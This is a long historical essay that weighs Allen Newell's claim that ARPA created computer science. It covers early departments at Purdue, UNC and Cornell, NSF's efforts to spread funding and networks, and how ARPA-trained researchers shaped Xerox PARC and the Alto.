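Newell also credited ARPA with too much. He described ALGOL, a programming language designed by an international committee, as strongly influenced by ARPA because Alan Perlis and John McCarthy had worked on it. But the committee published its best-known version, ALGOL 60, two years before IPTO existed, and Perlis and McCarthy became ARPA contractors later. This mistake is easy to make about people who were already doing important work when ARPA chose them.

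### Departments that ARPA did not start

Purdue University set up the first computer science department in the United States in October 1962, according to Rice and Rosen's *History of the Department*. Licklider arrived at ARPA that same month, so his office cannot have led to its creation. Rice and Rosen describe the department's work in the 1960s as defining courses, degree programs and, indirectly, the field itself. Newell thought that hardly anyone outside ARPA's circle was attempting this.

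Purdue's computer science department began with master's and doctoral programs. Purdue University's *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996* lists its first two doctorates in 1966, when American universities awarded only 19 in the subject. By 1968 the department had awarded 100 master's degrees and had ten regular faculty members. It did not get its own computer facility until 1978, after it had awarded 500 master's degrees. Purdue's experience suggests that a university could run a productive department without its own machine, although ARPA's main groups all wanted one they controlled from the start.

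The University of North Carolina's plans also began before IPTO. UNC-Chapel Hill traces its department to May 1962, when Frederick Brooks, a manager at IBM, interviewed to run the campus computation center. The job was not a good fit, but he gave a lecture called "Ten Research Problems in Computer Science" that excited several senior people at the university. They invited him back to lead a new computer science department, which he ran for 20 years. It opened in 1964, and UNC-Chapel Hill's *Comp-Sci Turns 50* (2014) calls it the country's second.

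His lecture is good evidence against Newell, because it shows that someone in industry thought of computer science as a field with its own research problems five months before Licklider took office. North Carolina had had a $2.4 million computer since 1959, and UNC A to Z's *Computers* names the Census Bureau and NSF as early partners in the computation center. The university may still have benefited from ARPA later. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) includes it among those that did graphics research with money from agencies such as DARPA and NSF.

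Cornell built its department around Juris Hartmanis, a theorist, and Gerard Salton, who brought a text-search system from Harvard. Another group wrote PL/C, a teaching version of an IBM programming language, and distributed it to 100 institutions. Like Purdue, the department did this work before it had its own computer.

In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh described the usual pattern. Academics became fascinated by computers while working in campus computing centers or in departments of mathematics or electrical engineering. There they could justify studying computers only as an aid to other subjects, so they set up programs where they could study computing for its own sake. They built courses from what people had learned by using the machines, such as how to write compilers and design computers. The founders of computer science at Stanford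 also followed this path. George Forsythe, a numerical analyst, is another exception to Newell's rule that mathematicians never imagined a computer science.

Professional societies helped computer science spread to universities that had no famous founders. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published a model curriculum, so universities no longer had to work out for themselves what to teach. The ACM's special interest groups also held conferences and published research. The National Research Council credits the ACM's graphics group with bringing together university researchers, companies and people who used graphics in art, entertainment, medicine and manufacturing. ARPA funded a good deal of early graphics research, but its own meetings were for its contractors.

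Newell thought that control of any science eventually passes to university departments, with some help from professional societies. He suggested checking how many people from ARPA's community sat on curriculum committees or became president of the ACM, and gave his own answer: "Once upon a time; not now."

Newell had a reasonable objection to using the dates of departments as evidence. He said that becoming a department in 1965 made no difference to daily life at Carnegie, because the computation center already had faculty, graduate students and research money. It had hired a young physicist as a professor of computation. Newell was probably right that a field can exist before its departments do. But Carnegie started its interdisciplinary doctorate in 1961, so dating the field from its first faculty and students would put more of its origin before IPTO.

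Newell was also unsure how much of an ARPA community there had been in the 1960s. He remembered working closely with a few places, and thought the wider community came with the ARPANET around 1970. He had found it silly to make all the investigators meet in one place, and said he probably skipped the 1967 meeting. By 1970 Purdue had already awarded 200 master's degrees in computer science, so a community that formed then could have strengthened the field but not founded it.

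### Did ARPA make the field grow faster?

Computer science grew enormously in thirty years. The figures below come from the National Research Council's *Federal Support for Research Infrastructure* (1999), except the number of graduate students, which comes from its *Lessons from History*.

| Measure | Mid-1960s | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments awarding doctorates, US and Canada | 6 (1965) | 148 |
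| Graduate students | 257 (1966) | 11,500 |
| Doctorates awarded in the year | 19 (1966) | over 900 |
| Bachelor's degrees awarded in the year | 89 (1966) | 25,000 |

By 1975, 56 departments were awarding doctorates. Universities added about five such departments a year in the first decade and 4.6 a year in the next two. Only five of IPTO's first nine contractors were universities, and the office added new contractors slowly, so most of the 56 departments must have started without a large ARPA contract.

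ARPA could still have sped up this growth by training people whom other universities hired. Roberts thought trained people were the office's main contribution. He argued the big contracts gave universities a base for expanding whole departments and created excitement that attracted students. He also believed one could almost track the people from those projects into leading jobs across the industry, but he didn't give a count.

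ARPA's centers could not have supplied most of the first professors. Purdue had ten regular faculty members in 1968. At that size, the 50 departments that appeared between 1965 and 1975 would have needed 500 people, but universities awarded only 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966. The early departments had to recruit from mathematics, engineering and industry, as Haigh's account suggests. ARPA's students could have mattered more by the early 1970s, when more of them had graduated.

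The timing of ARPA's spending also counts against the idea that it drove the growth. Roberts said that IPTO's money for basic research at universities stayed at about the $15 million Licklider had established. His figures are unreliable, but if he was broadly right, the number of doctoral departments grew about ninefold while ARPA's support for basic university research hardly grew.

Jobs probably explain more of the growth, especially among undergraduates. Universities awarded 42,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1986, up from 89 twenty years earlier, but the number fell to 25,000 by 1995. The National Research Council attributes the fall to students' changing preferences, the job market, and universities moving students out of crowded departments. Companies would have wanted programmers even without ARPA. Even in 1963, the government paid for only 35 percent of IBM's research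 and development in computing. Roberts acknowledged that the industry's success had also attracted students, though he thought ARPA's research had helped create the jobs.

It is easier to argue that ARPA sped up research. According to the National Research Council, ARPA was providing more money for computer science research than all other federal agencies combined within two years of IPTO's founding. Other funders might have replaced part of that money, but probably not all of it and not immediately. Consistent federal figures on computer science funding begin only in 1976, so it is hard to say how many years ARPA's funding saved. A few years seems plausible for the field as a whole, though the difference was probably much larger for artificial intelligence.

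### Why artificial intelligence needed ARPA more than theory did

Artificial intelligence began with funding from sources other than ARPA. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, for which McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence." Newell and Herbert Simon did their first work in the field with help from RAND, which the Air Force supported. The Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's early neural networks, programs that learned by adjusting connections between simulated neurons.

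In his other Communications of the ACM essay, Haigh gave three reasons why artificial intelligence then became so dependent on a few government offices. Its researchers worked in a handful of well-connected laboratories, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that a company could sell. ARPA reportedly spent more on artificial intelligence than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

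Companies were an unlikely substitute for ARPA. National Research Council historians found that IBM and AT&T both started small artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s. Both cut them back and turned to more practical topics when they realized that basic research might not lead to products for more than a decade.

Theoretical computer science deals with questions such as how many steps even the best program needs to solve a problem. A theorist can do much of this work with paper and a few good students. NSF's small grants suited this work, and the agency had been making some since 1955.

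Numerical analysts could often use the computers that a campus already had. Someone studying how errors build up in a long calculation could leave the job at the computing center and come back the next day. McCarthy's group at Stanford wanted a robot to look at an object and pick it up, which required a computer that could respond while the arm was moving. Numerical analysts also had backing from other departments, because physicists and engineers wanted better methods for their own calculations. The Office of Naval Research had supported numerical analysis for years before ARPA existed.

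The difference in money caused resentment. Newell remembered that many people in programming suspected that artificial intelligence was intellectually dubious and perhaps even immoral, because its researchers wanted to build intelligent machines instead of helping people. They also envied its resources. He thought Stanford's computer science department was very poor while McCarthy's laboratory was rich. He had many conversations with Forsythe, who was in anguish over how to get more from the administration. Forsythe did not blame McCarthy, and in Newell's view was glad the laboratory was there.

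The history of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, suggests that computer science could have become respectable with less artificial intelligence. The ACM first gave the award in 1966, and four of the first eleven winners worked on artificial intelligence. After Newell and Simon won in 1975, nobody in artificial intelligence won for 19 years, while nine theorists did, including Hartmanis of Cornell. Haigh thought that theory gave computer science intellectual standing because it was so clearly mathematical. A good part of the field's academic reputation therefore came from theory, which depended much less on ARPA.

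Even artificial intelligence spread well beyond ARPA's laboratories. Haigh found that membership in SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for the subject, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, as ARPA became less generous. By then one ACM member in eleven belonged to the group. Many were probably only curious, but an audience that large could support courses and conferences that did not depend on ARPA.

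### What ARPA changed about the research

ARPA's money clearly made some kinds of work much more common, and networks are the best example. Roberts said in 1989 that somebody would have built them without ARPA, but later. This claim is more careful than the one he made in 1974, and some evidence supports it. Donald Davies' group in Britain had the idea of packet switching, in which a network divides messages into small blocks that can share the same lines, but could not get the money to build a large network. Telephone companies preferred to reserve a channel for each call. Roberts later got approval at one of them, GTE, for a packet switch that would carry voice, but the company canceled it after he left.

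Graphics had a similar problem. The National Research Council found that a few companies, including General Electric, followed Ivan Sutherland's early work on virtual reality but soon realized that products were many years away. Without government money, researchers would probably have had to wait until computers were cheap enough to interest companies again.

Time-sharing is a weaker example because MIT and BBN had working systems before ARPA paid for any. ARPA made such systems larger and more common. Newell thought artificial intelligence had slowed in the early 1960s because McCarthy and others worked on time-sharing instead. He called this a myth because nobody had measured the effect, though he said it was probably true. But McCarthy had wanted time-sharing before Licklider had any money to offer, so ARPA did not persuade him to change direction.

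Historians disagree about how much the military shaped this research. Haigh cites Paul Edwards, who argued in *The Closed World* that ARPA drew artificial intelligence into a Cold War effort to protect the United States with high technology, and that Licklider's ideas about interactive computing came out of command and control. Haigh was inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who had diverted a little of the Pentagon's money to their own interests. McCarthy's recollection that ARPA never tried to influence his work supports Haigh, though Edwards could reply that ARPA could shape research without giving orders, by choosing which researchers to fund.

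That choice may also have mattered within artificial intelligence. The leaders of ARPA's three main AI laboratories favored symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Haigh points to an analysis showing that researchers cited work on neural networks more than symbolic work in the 1950s and early 1960s, but much less in the 1970s and 1980s. ARPA's spending probably contributed to the change, but so did the serious technical limits of early neural networks, some of which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicized in a well-known book. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so ARPA may have helped to keep a promising approach small for a long time. Nobody could have known this in 1963, and the computers of the day could not have run anything like current systems.

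Some results would have appeared without ARPA. In 1968 a group building a robot at SRI published A*, which became a standard method for finding a good route. Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method that had no connection to artificial intelligence.

### Who became the leaders

There is a strong case that ARPA influenced which universities led the field. Newell pointed out in 1991 that the top departments, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, were still ones that DARPA supported. He added that Berkeley, which he placed fourth, had become strongly DARPA-supported too. Haigh found the first three still at the top in 2023. Purdue had the first department, but Newell did not include it in this group. Founding a department early evidently mattered less than having famous researchers and the money to support them.

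The same few people kept their influence as the subject grew. Almost 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international conference on artificial intelligence. Six of its nine invited papers came from a small group that ARPA had supported for years: Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those students.

MIT and Stanford might have led the field without ARPA. They received an unusually large share of military research money in the 1950s, before IPTO existed, and Newell thought it inconceivable that Licklider would have started such a program without MIT. Licklider looked for the best people, so the effect of his money is hard to separate from their ability.

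Carnegie is a more useful case because it had less prestige to begin with. It had Newell, Simon and Perlis, and Richard K. Mellon's gift, so it would probably have had a good department anyway. In Haigh's account, Carnegie's early success with computers and artificial intelligence benefited the whole university and brought it substantial money from ARPA by the 1970s. Still, it is hard to see how Carnegie could have competed with MIT for so long without that money. Michigan had a capable computing group and an ARPA contract for graphics, but lost the contract after a dispute. Newell remembered only that Michigan's people were there one Sunday and gone the next. One of the office's directors told Norberg that the group had spent much of its effort trying to make time-sharing work on an IBM computer, and that the director did not want to subsidize IBM.

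Newell's claim that ARPA created computer science is therefore wrong if it means that the field would not have existed without ARPA. Without the office, American universities would probably still have had dozens of computer science departments by the mid-1970s, teaching programming, theory and numerical analysis. There would have been fewer large laboratories, and most people would have waited longer to use a computer interactively or over a network. Artificial intelligence, the subject in which Newell spent his career, might have remained a specialty of small groups scattered among psychology, mathematics and engineering, so his claim is closest to true there.

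## What did concentrating the money cost, and what did NSF do about it?

ARPA's money helped a few departments stay ahead of the rest, and by the late 1970s researchers elsewhere were complaining that they couldn't keep up. In *An Interview with W. Richards Adrion* (Aspray 1990), Adrion, who ran NSF's main program for helping those researchers, said that only MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had the facilities to compete with the research laboratories of companies like IBM and Xerox.

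### How uneven was the funding?

In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of a later DARPA program, Roland counted eight university centers of excellence that IPTO had created. Most of the money went to a few institutions, including the three that Adrion named. People joked that the "MAC" in Project MAC stood for "More Assets for Cambridge". Illinois, Utah and Columbia were also centers but soon dropped out of the group.

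MIT's share was probably the largest. According to the National Research Council, IPTO's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. If it grew steadily between those years, it totaled about $138 million from 1963 to 1970, and the $25 million for MIT's Project MAC was 18 percent of that. But IPTO also paid companies such as SDC and BBN. If universities got half of the total, Project MAC got more than a third of the universities' money.

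Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory got much less. Its $1.25 million a year would have been less than 5 percent of IPTO's 1971 budget.

ARPA could ignore geography because its job was to support technology for the Defense Department. If three universities could do the work, it had no reason to fund a fourth just for being in another part of the country. NSF had to support science throughout the country, so it deliberately spread its awards among many universities.

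### The case for a few strong centers

Computers were expensive. If ARPA had divided Project MAC's $3.1 million a year equally among 50 universities, each would have received $62,000, about half the price of an SDS 940 computer, before paying any staff. Roland accepted that powerful computing had to be highly centralized in the 1960s and early 1970s, when it depended on mainframes. This argument for concentrating the money weakened as computers got cheaper.

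Large systems also needed teams. Robert Taylor could not remember IPTO ever funding one person's work. He thought universities mostly rewarded individual projects, which made research on whole systems especially hard to fund and manage there. NSF's reviewers were unlikely to support a large team in the 1960s, so if ARPA had also kept to small grants, hardly anyone would have paid for work on the scale of Project MAC.

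Spreading money thinly could hurt students too. Adrion recalled that one manager of NSF's theoretical computer science program tried to fund as many people as possible with as little money as possible. About 80 percent of applicants got a grant that year, but the grants paid for almost no graduate students. ARPA's multiyear contracts gave students more security.

### What other universities lost

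ARPA probably took little money away from other universities. If it had spent less at MIT, the Pentagon might well have used the savings for something other than computer science. The other universities were hurt mainly in the competition for people.

As Roland described it, good researchers and equipment attracted more good researchers, and then more money. Departments that might have become excellent never got the chance, and most students attended universities with only second-rate staff and equipment.

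The National Research Council found that ARPA trained generations of young researchers at the centers but did little to help them continue the same work at other universities. By Adrion's account, MIT's graduates would stay at MIT or go to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or a company, but they would not go to Cornell, which had no network connection to their friends at MIT and lacked the facilities for their research. The council saw one benefit in this, because graduates who could not stay in ARPA's circle spread its ideas and tools more quickly.

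The available job figures do not show a mass departure from universities. According to the National Research Council, 57 percent of new computer science PhDs whose jobs were known went into academia in 1975, and 29 percent went into industry. By 1985 the figures were 46 percent and 35 percent, though the number taking academic jobs had risen from 137 to 191. But these figures cover every specialty, so the loss among people who built systems could have been much larger.

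ARPA also concentrated its money on certain topics. Norberg wrote that IPTO designed its programs around specific objectives rather than to support computing research in general. The National Academies' *Computing the Future* described the agency as choosing areas of possible military interest and paying mostly for experimental and prototype systems. This left large parts of the field to NSF. In its budget request for 1979, NSF said it provided about 80 percent of the support for theoretical computer science, apart from numerical analysis, and nearly all the support for basic research in software engineering.

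Roland worried that a few institutions with similar views could also suppress new ideas, because their members had so much influence over journals, conferences and fellowships. This is plausible, though the centers had a lot of freedom to disagree with their funder. Allen Newell said that once ARPA had paid Carnegie, "that was our money now". Newell's account fits the early years better than Lawrence Roberts' time, when he told MIT to stop working on compilers.

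NSF's system could narrow a subject too. Most theorists had nowhere to apply except one NSF program, so even with peer review, its manager's tastes affected what they studied. Adrion remembered one manager who favored theory with applications, such as cryptography and databases, and cut support for the core of the subject. The next manager reversed this, and several of the newer topics lost their support.

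The concentration of power also created conflicts of interest. Roberts recruited Robert Kahn to ARPA in 1972, and Kahn recommended Roberts to run Telenet, a new company that sold network services. Ivan Sutherland funded the graphics center at Utah while at IPTO, and later joined the university and helped start a company there. Roland was surprised to find so little criticism of these arrangements. He thought people did not want to quibble with men who had contributed so much, but the people who knew most about the arrangements were also often benefiting from them.

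A less obvious drawback was that ARPA's researchers did not learn to write good proposals. Adrion said that people who built systems were used to asking for money to try something they thought would work, without having to explain what they wanted to prove or how they would test it. When they applied to NSF, reviewers often preferred the theorists' proposals, which were clearer and better planned.

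### Computers and courses for everyone else

NSF began by helping universities buy computers, before anyone worried about ARPA favoring certain universities. Its yearly spending on campus computing centers grew from $200,000 in 1958 to $10.6 million in 1968. *Computers and Science* (2026), a set of research slides, notes that NSF required universities to make the computers available to the whole campus. By 1969 all the research-intensive universities had digital computers.

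That condition made sense for physicists and chemists but was awkward for computer scientists. Testing a new operating system might crash the machine, and a computing center could not allow that while other departments were waiting for results.

In 1967 NSF combined its computing programs into an Office of Computing Activities, which reported to NSF's director. The office spent $5.3 million in 1968 on regional networks, so colleges too small to run a computing center could use another university's machine. It also helped universities start computer science programs. Between 1968 and 1970 NSF committed $12.3 million to training, new curricula and computer-assisted teaching.

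NSF spent some of this money on meetings, including a five-day conference on computer science education at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The invitation, which is in the same file as a letter from Olsen (1969), the founder of the Digital Equipment Corporation, was on the letterhead of Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. At least one of ARPA's main centers was therefore helping NSF decide what other universities should teach.

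In the early 1970s NSF stopped funding new computing centers and moved the educational programs out of its computing office. The office's budget fell by half between 1972 and 1973, to $10 million, but its spending on basic research had more than doubled since 1971, from $4.1 million to $9 million. By 1977 NSF was the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science, though most of its grants were still too small to pay for a laboratory like McCarthy's.

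### The alarm over experimental research

Kent Curtis, who headed computer science at NSF, had been hearing about this problem since around 1972. NSF asked every department that awarded doctorates for comments, then held a workshop on the problem in Washington in November 1978. The result was *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, a report by Bell, Galler and colleagues. Jerome Feldman and William Sutherland edited it, and the ACM published it in September 1979.

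People from inside and outside ARPA's circle wrote the report. Ivan Sutherland had run IPTO, while others worked at IBM, Bell Laboratories and the Digital Equipment Corporation. The companies had an interest in the subject because they hired the graduates, but they were also hiring the professors universities needed to train more. The ACM's executive committee called the situation a crisis in its own paper, published alongside the report.

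The report got a quick response. *What is experimental computer science*, a 1980 letter from the ACM's president, listed new NSF programs for research centers and new researchers, more cooperation between NSF and ARPA, and modest cash grants and equipment discounts from companies. It also noted that experts disagreed about what "experimental" meant. Many people used the word for building a system to find out whether an idea worked, but building something is not necessarily an experiment. Adrion's complaint about badly planned proposals suggests that the disagreement was about more than terminology.

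### Could NSF create more Project MACs?

NSF's main response was the Coordinated Experimental Research program, which began in 1981. Its annual spending grew from $5.7 million that year to $15 million in 1985. Over those five years it spent $53.9 million, 35 percent of all spending by NSF's computer science division.

| NSF program | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Campus computing centers | 1958–70 | $66 million |
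| Education and training | 1968–70 | $12.3 million |
| Computer research equipment | 1977–85 | $13.1 million |
| Coordinated Experimental Research | 1981–85 | $53.9 million |

The program was still small beside ARPA's early spending. It cost an average of $10.8 million a year, but consumer prices had roughly tripled since the mid-1960s, so in real terms NSF was spending only slightly more on the whole program than the amount ARPA had spent each year on Project MAC.

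NSF's planners originally hoped to fund as many as 30 centers, some with a large shared research project like MAC. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon agreed not to compete. According to legend they offered to stay out, though Adrion suspected that NSF's advisers had made the offer for them.

The first seven or eight proposals were mostly poor. Adrion said several departments had stapled together their professors' separate requests. Only the University of Washington, which had apparently been preparing for several years, won an award. It proposed to build an operating system and asked for students and postdoctoral researchers as well as equipment. It partly succeeded over the next five years.

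In the second year NSF received 20 or 25 proposals, many of them good. Reviewers ranked Berkeley's first, but NSF persuaded DARPA to pay for it so that NSF could use its own money elsewhere. NSF funded Illinois, Cornell, Yale and Wisconsin. Illinois needed new equipment partly because DARPA had reduced its support. Cornell had mainly theorists who wanted to try experimental work.

NSF could not afford everything these departments wanted, so it cut back on most things other than equipment and support staff. Later applicants noticed and asked for equipment. Reviewers turned down large research projects proposed by Purdue, Princeton and Massachusetts, though NSF paid for parts of them through other programs. Adrion explained that when reviewers had more good proposals than NSF could fund, they chose the safer ones. A panel could agree more easily that a department needed better computers than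 that one ambitious research idea was worth the risk.

The program itself also began to concentrate money. Departments used their awards to improve, then beat newcomers when they applied for renewals. Soon almost no money was left for new departments. NSF limited spending on renewals and created a smaller program for departments that had, for example, six good researchers out of twenty. NSF used peer review, but it still ended up with some of the same pattern as ARPA, whose managers had been free to keep funding the same people.

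### A cheaper network

NSF paid for a computer network, CSNET, as part of the same program. Around 1970 or 1972, NSF's advisers had asked for a network for all computer scientists, but officials at NSF and in the White House budget office resisted for most of the decade. One senior NSF official thought researchers should just use the ARPANET, although most departments could not get access.

Larry Landweber of the University of Wisconsin proposed to connect departments to the ARPANET with fast leased lines and the small computers that handled its traffic. Reviewers said this would be very expensive. Curtis paid for a study and a workshop anyway, and the participants designed a network with several levels of service. Some members used the ARPANET, others used Telenet, and those with the least money used PhoneNet, which carried only email. Kahn, by then in charge of IPTO, agreed to link the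 new network to the ARPANET at essentially no charge.

PhoneNet was a cheap service that let departments try email without buying a fast connection, which mattered because some did not yet know whether they wanted a network. At the University of Connecticut, Adrion met people who considered a network a huge waste of money, since they could telephone or visit anyone they needed to talk to.

By 1985 CSNET linked more than 170 universities, companies and government research organizations. Adrion remembered the cost as $2.5 million or $3 million, or less than $18,000 per organization. That excludes the unpaid work of several professors and their students, who spent about three years getting the network running. Adrion thought the service was terrible but considered CSNET one of NSF's most successful projects, because people joined to reach colleagues who were already on it.

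### Which gaps narrowed?

NSF did most to narrow the gap in basic access. By the mid-1980s a computer scientist outside ARPA's circle could usually use a computer and was much more likely than before to have email. Adrion recalled that departments such as Cornell's and Wisconsin's later moved from PhoneNet to the ARPANET, as DARPA became interested in more places and paid to connect them.

The gap in laboratories narrowed for a smaller group of departments. In 1990 Adrion said that Cornell and Wisconsin had become widely recognized for research on computer systems and bore almost no resemblance to what they had been in 1981. He had run the program and had reason to think well of it, and these departments were already strong enough to win its awards. But both had worked mostly on theory before, so the equipment probably helped them change direction.

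But Adrion thought that most departments below about the top 25 or 30 had too few good researchers to win a general award. If the number of departments awarding doctorates grew steadily between 1975 and 1995, there were about 100 in 1985. So even if all the top 30 had become strong, most departments would still have been outside that group.

The leading institutions also stayed ahead. In 1990 people were still talking about bringing some 30 institutions up to the level of the top three or four, much the same goal as in 1979. New PhDs continued to move toward industry, and by 1995 only 37 percent were taking academic jobs. Industry's demand for them was so strong that better university laboratories alone could not have reversed the trend.

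### How the two agencies complemented each other

Like the Office of Naval Research, NSF often tried out ideas that ARPA later funded on a larger scale. Adrion said that NSF would put perhaps $20,000 into an idea before its inventor took it to ARPA. His example was work at Michigan that influenced the design of the ILLIAC IV supercomputer. He could not give one in artificial intelligence, which NSF had hardly funded until later.

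NSF could also fund ideas that DARPA had rejected. Michael Stonebraker at Berkeley wanted to build a relational database, which stores information in tables that users can search and combine. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research declined because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. According to the National Research Council, NSF paid for it instead, along with two other military offices. The resulting system, Ingres, helped make relational databases a dominant technology. If there had been only one funder, with the same priorities as DARPA, that work might have been delayed by years.

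In other cases DARPA started something expensive and NSF opened it to more people. DARPA supported MOSIS, a service that combined chip designs from many researchers into one manufacturing run. A university could get a few experimental chips within ten weeks without owning a factory. At first only DARPA's chip researchers and other defense contractors could use it. NSF took over its administration in 1982 and admitted its own researchers, and by 1989 people at more than 360 institutions had used it. MOSIS widened access to chip manufacturing as CSNET had widened access to email, and it reached far more universities than NSF could have equipped separately.

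Patents offer a rough check on whether NSF's smaller grants produced useful research. The National Research Council examined the computing papers that American patents cited in 1993 and 1994. Of the papers with funding information, 22 percent acknowledged NSF and 6 percent acknowledged DARPA, although the Defense Department had spent about three times as much as NSF on computer science research since 1976. The comparison favors NSF because it mostly funded university research that leads to papers, while much of the military money went to companies and applied work. The comparison is also of little use for judging the 1960s. But it is good evidence that useful research came from many places ARPA had never chosen as centers.

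## How did ARPA's researchers come to shape Xerox PARC and the computer industry?

ARPA's researchers took their ideas into industry mostly by changing jobs. The best-known move began in 1970, when Xerox, a copier company, was setting up its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Its head, the physicist George Pake, had helped bring Wesley Clark's group from MIT to Washington University in St. Louis. Pake asked Clark for advice about computing, and Clark told him about Robert Taylor, who had left ARPA and was not enjoying his job at Utah.

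Xerox had recently bought Scientific Data Systems (SDS), the manufacturer of the 940, and Pake wanted the computing group to support it. Taylor told McJones that he had replied that nobody any good would work there, because SDS had no respect for computer research. Taylor suggested putting computers into offices, where Xerox already had customers. Pake said only "Oh", but offered him a job a few weeks later. Taylor agreed to build a computer science laboratory but not to be its official head, because he did not want to spend his time with headquarters. Pake was happy with this, since Taylor had no doctorate.

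### Whom Taylor hired

Taylor was lucky to be recruiting when the Berkeley Computer Corporation, which several members of Berkeley's Project Genie had started, was running out of money. He hired Butler Lampson, Charles Thacker, Peter Deutsch, James Mitchell and Richard Shoup from the company. He also recruited Alan Kay, who had moved from Utah to Stanford, for a neighboring laboratory at PARC that worked on software and applications. William English, who had built the first mouse in Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, also came to PARC, and other members of that laboratory followed.

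Taylor said he looked for people who thought his plan made sense, but cared more that he already knew they were really good. Few companies could have hired this way, but Taylor had spent several years visiting the leading laboratories and deciding which to fund, so he knew who had done the work.

The new staff wanted a PDP-10 because it could run TENEX. Pake insisted that they use an SDS machine, the Sigma 7. Taylor asked him to invite the Sigma 7's designers to a discussion, where Lampson, Thacker and Mitchell criticized the machine so thoroughly that Pake gave in. Buying a computer from SDS's bitter rival would still have embarrassed Xerox, so the group built its own copy of the PDP-10. They called it MAXC, partly as a joke about Max Palevsky, the head of SDS, with whom Taylor had quarreled at the Pentagon.

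### What Utah contributed

Kay was one of several students from the University of Utah whose work reached industry. Researchers at the university's ARPA-funded graphics center tried to make computers draw solid objects realistically, which requires working out which surfaces are hidden behind others and how bright each visible surface should be.

John Warnock published a method for handling hidden surfaces in 1969. The computer examines a square part of the picture. If the square is empty or one surface fills it, the computer can color it immediately. Otherwise it cuts the square into four and examines each piece the same way, until every piece is simple or no bigger than a dot. It therefore spends most of its time on the complicated parts of the picture.

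Henri Gouraud, another Utah student, improved the shading. Programs usually represented a curved object as many flat panels, and if each panel had a single brightness, the object looked like a cut gem. Gouraud's program calculated the brightness at the corners of each panel and blended it across the panel. If the brightness is 40 at one edge and 80 at the other, ten steps away, it rises by 4 at each step. With this blending, the boundaries between panels almost disappear. Bui Tuong Phong then blended the direction the surface faced instead, and calculated the brightness at every dot. This took longer but could show a small shiny spot in the middle of a panel, which Gouraud's method would miss.

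According to the National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003), shading methods that researchers developed with defense money reached consumer products only in the 1990s, long after more expensive machines had used them. David Evans and Ivan Sutherland started a company in Salt Lake City, and their students founded several well-known ones. Warnock went to PARC before he co-founded Adobe, Edwin Catmull co-founded the film studio Pixar, and James Clark founded Silicon Graphics, which made computers for three-dimensional images.

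### The Alto and its predecessors

Taylor wanted PARC to build a computer around its display, because people take in information fastest through their eyes. By Taylor's account, Lampson later admitted that the group had not understood the idea. They had just built a time-sharing system at Berkeley and wanted to build a better one, so they built MAXC first. Building it was useful practice. The group found reliable local parts suppliers, which helped Thacker win a bet that they could build the next machine in four months.

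That machine was the Alto, a computer for one person, which first ran in 1973. Each dot on its screen corresponded to one bit of memory, so a program could show any font or drawing by changing the bits. The screen had 606 by 808 dots and so used 489,648 bits, nearly half the memory of the Altos in Taylor's laboratory. Kay helped pay for the first machines but regretted ordering less memory for his own.

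Taylor emphasized that the Alto was a whole system, with a network, printers and electronic mail. Most of its parts had predecessors outside Xerox:

| At PARC | Earlier work | Who had paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and windows | Engelbart's system at SRI | NASA, ARPA and the Air Force |
| Ethernet | Radio network at the University of Hawaii | ARPA, among others |
| Smalltalk | Kay's FLEX machine at Utah | ARPA |
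| | Sketchpad at Lincoln Laboratory | The armed services |
| | Simula, a Norwegian programming language | A Norwegian research institute |
| Laser printer | Experiments at Xerox's older laboratory near Rochester, New York | Xerox |

Taylor had helped fund the mouse's development while he was at NASA. Engelbart demonstrated it in 1968, along with on-screen windows. His system ran on a shared computer, whereas each Alto user had a whole machine.

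Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs developed Ethernet, with help from Thacker and Lampson, to connect the Altos. Metcalfe had worked on MIT's connection to the ARPANET and had studied the Hawaiian network for his doctorate. In Hawaii, each station sent its message by radio whenever it was ready. If two messages collided, neither sender got an acknowledgment, and each waited a random time before trying again. Metcalfe and Boggs used a cable instead of radio. Each computer listened before sending, waited if the cable was busy, and stopped immediately if it detected a collision.

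They also made computers wait longer when the network was crowded. In the later standard version of Ethernet, two computers that collide each choose at random between two waiting times, so they have a 1 in 2 chance of colliding again. If they do, they choose from four times, and after another collision, from eight. The chance that all three retries fail is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 64, so the computers can share the network without a central machine to decide whose turn it is.

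Programs in Smalltalk, Kay's programming language, consist of objects, each holding some data and the instructions for using it. A drawing program can send the same "draw" command to a circle and a square, and each object uses its own instructions to carry it out. A programmer can add a triangle later without rewriting the rest. In his thesis on the FLEX machine, Kay had wanted a computer "cheap enough to be owned (like a grand piano)".

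Simula already had objects in the 1960s, before Smalltalk, and McJones, who worked at Xerox from 1976, remembered that the main Alto software used BCPL and then Mesa. The National Research Council therefore goes too far in calling Smalltalk the first object-oriented language and in saying that most of the Alto's software used it.

### What Taylor kept and what Xerox added

Taylor kept ARPA's practice of finding very able people and giving them a lot of freedom. He also kept its preference for teams that built whole systems, work he thought universities seldom rewarded. ARPA's investigators met once a year, but Taylor's laboratory met every week, and its members depended on one another's programs and machines every day. Systems builders could take hard mathematical problems to the theorists Taylor had hired.

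Xerox could pay for many copies of the same computer and bought one for each researcher, whereas ARPA had usually bought one large machine for a laboratory to share. Taylor remembered that Xerox built 4,000 or 5,000 Altos, but Thacker, writing more than 20 years closer to the events, estimated about 60 of the original design and 1,500 of a later one. Thacker's estimate is more reliable because he designed the machine. Even with that smaller number, Xerox could learn what happened when a whole organization used personal computers, which no university could have done at the time.

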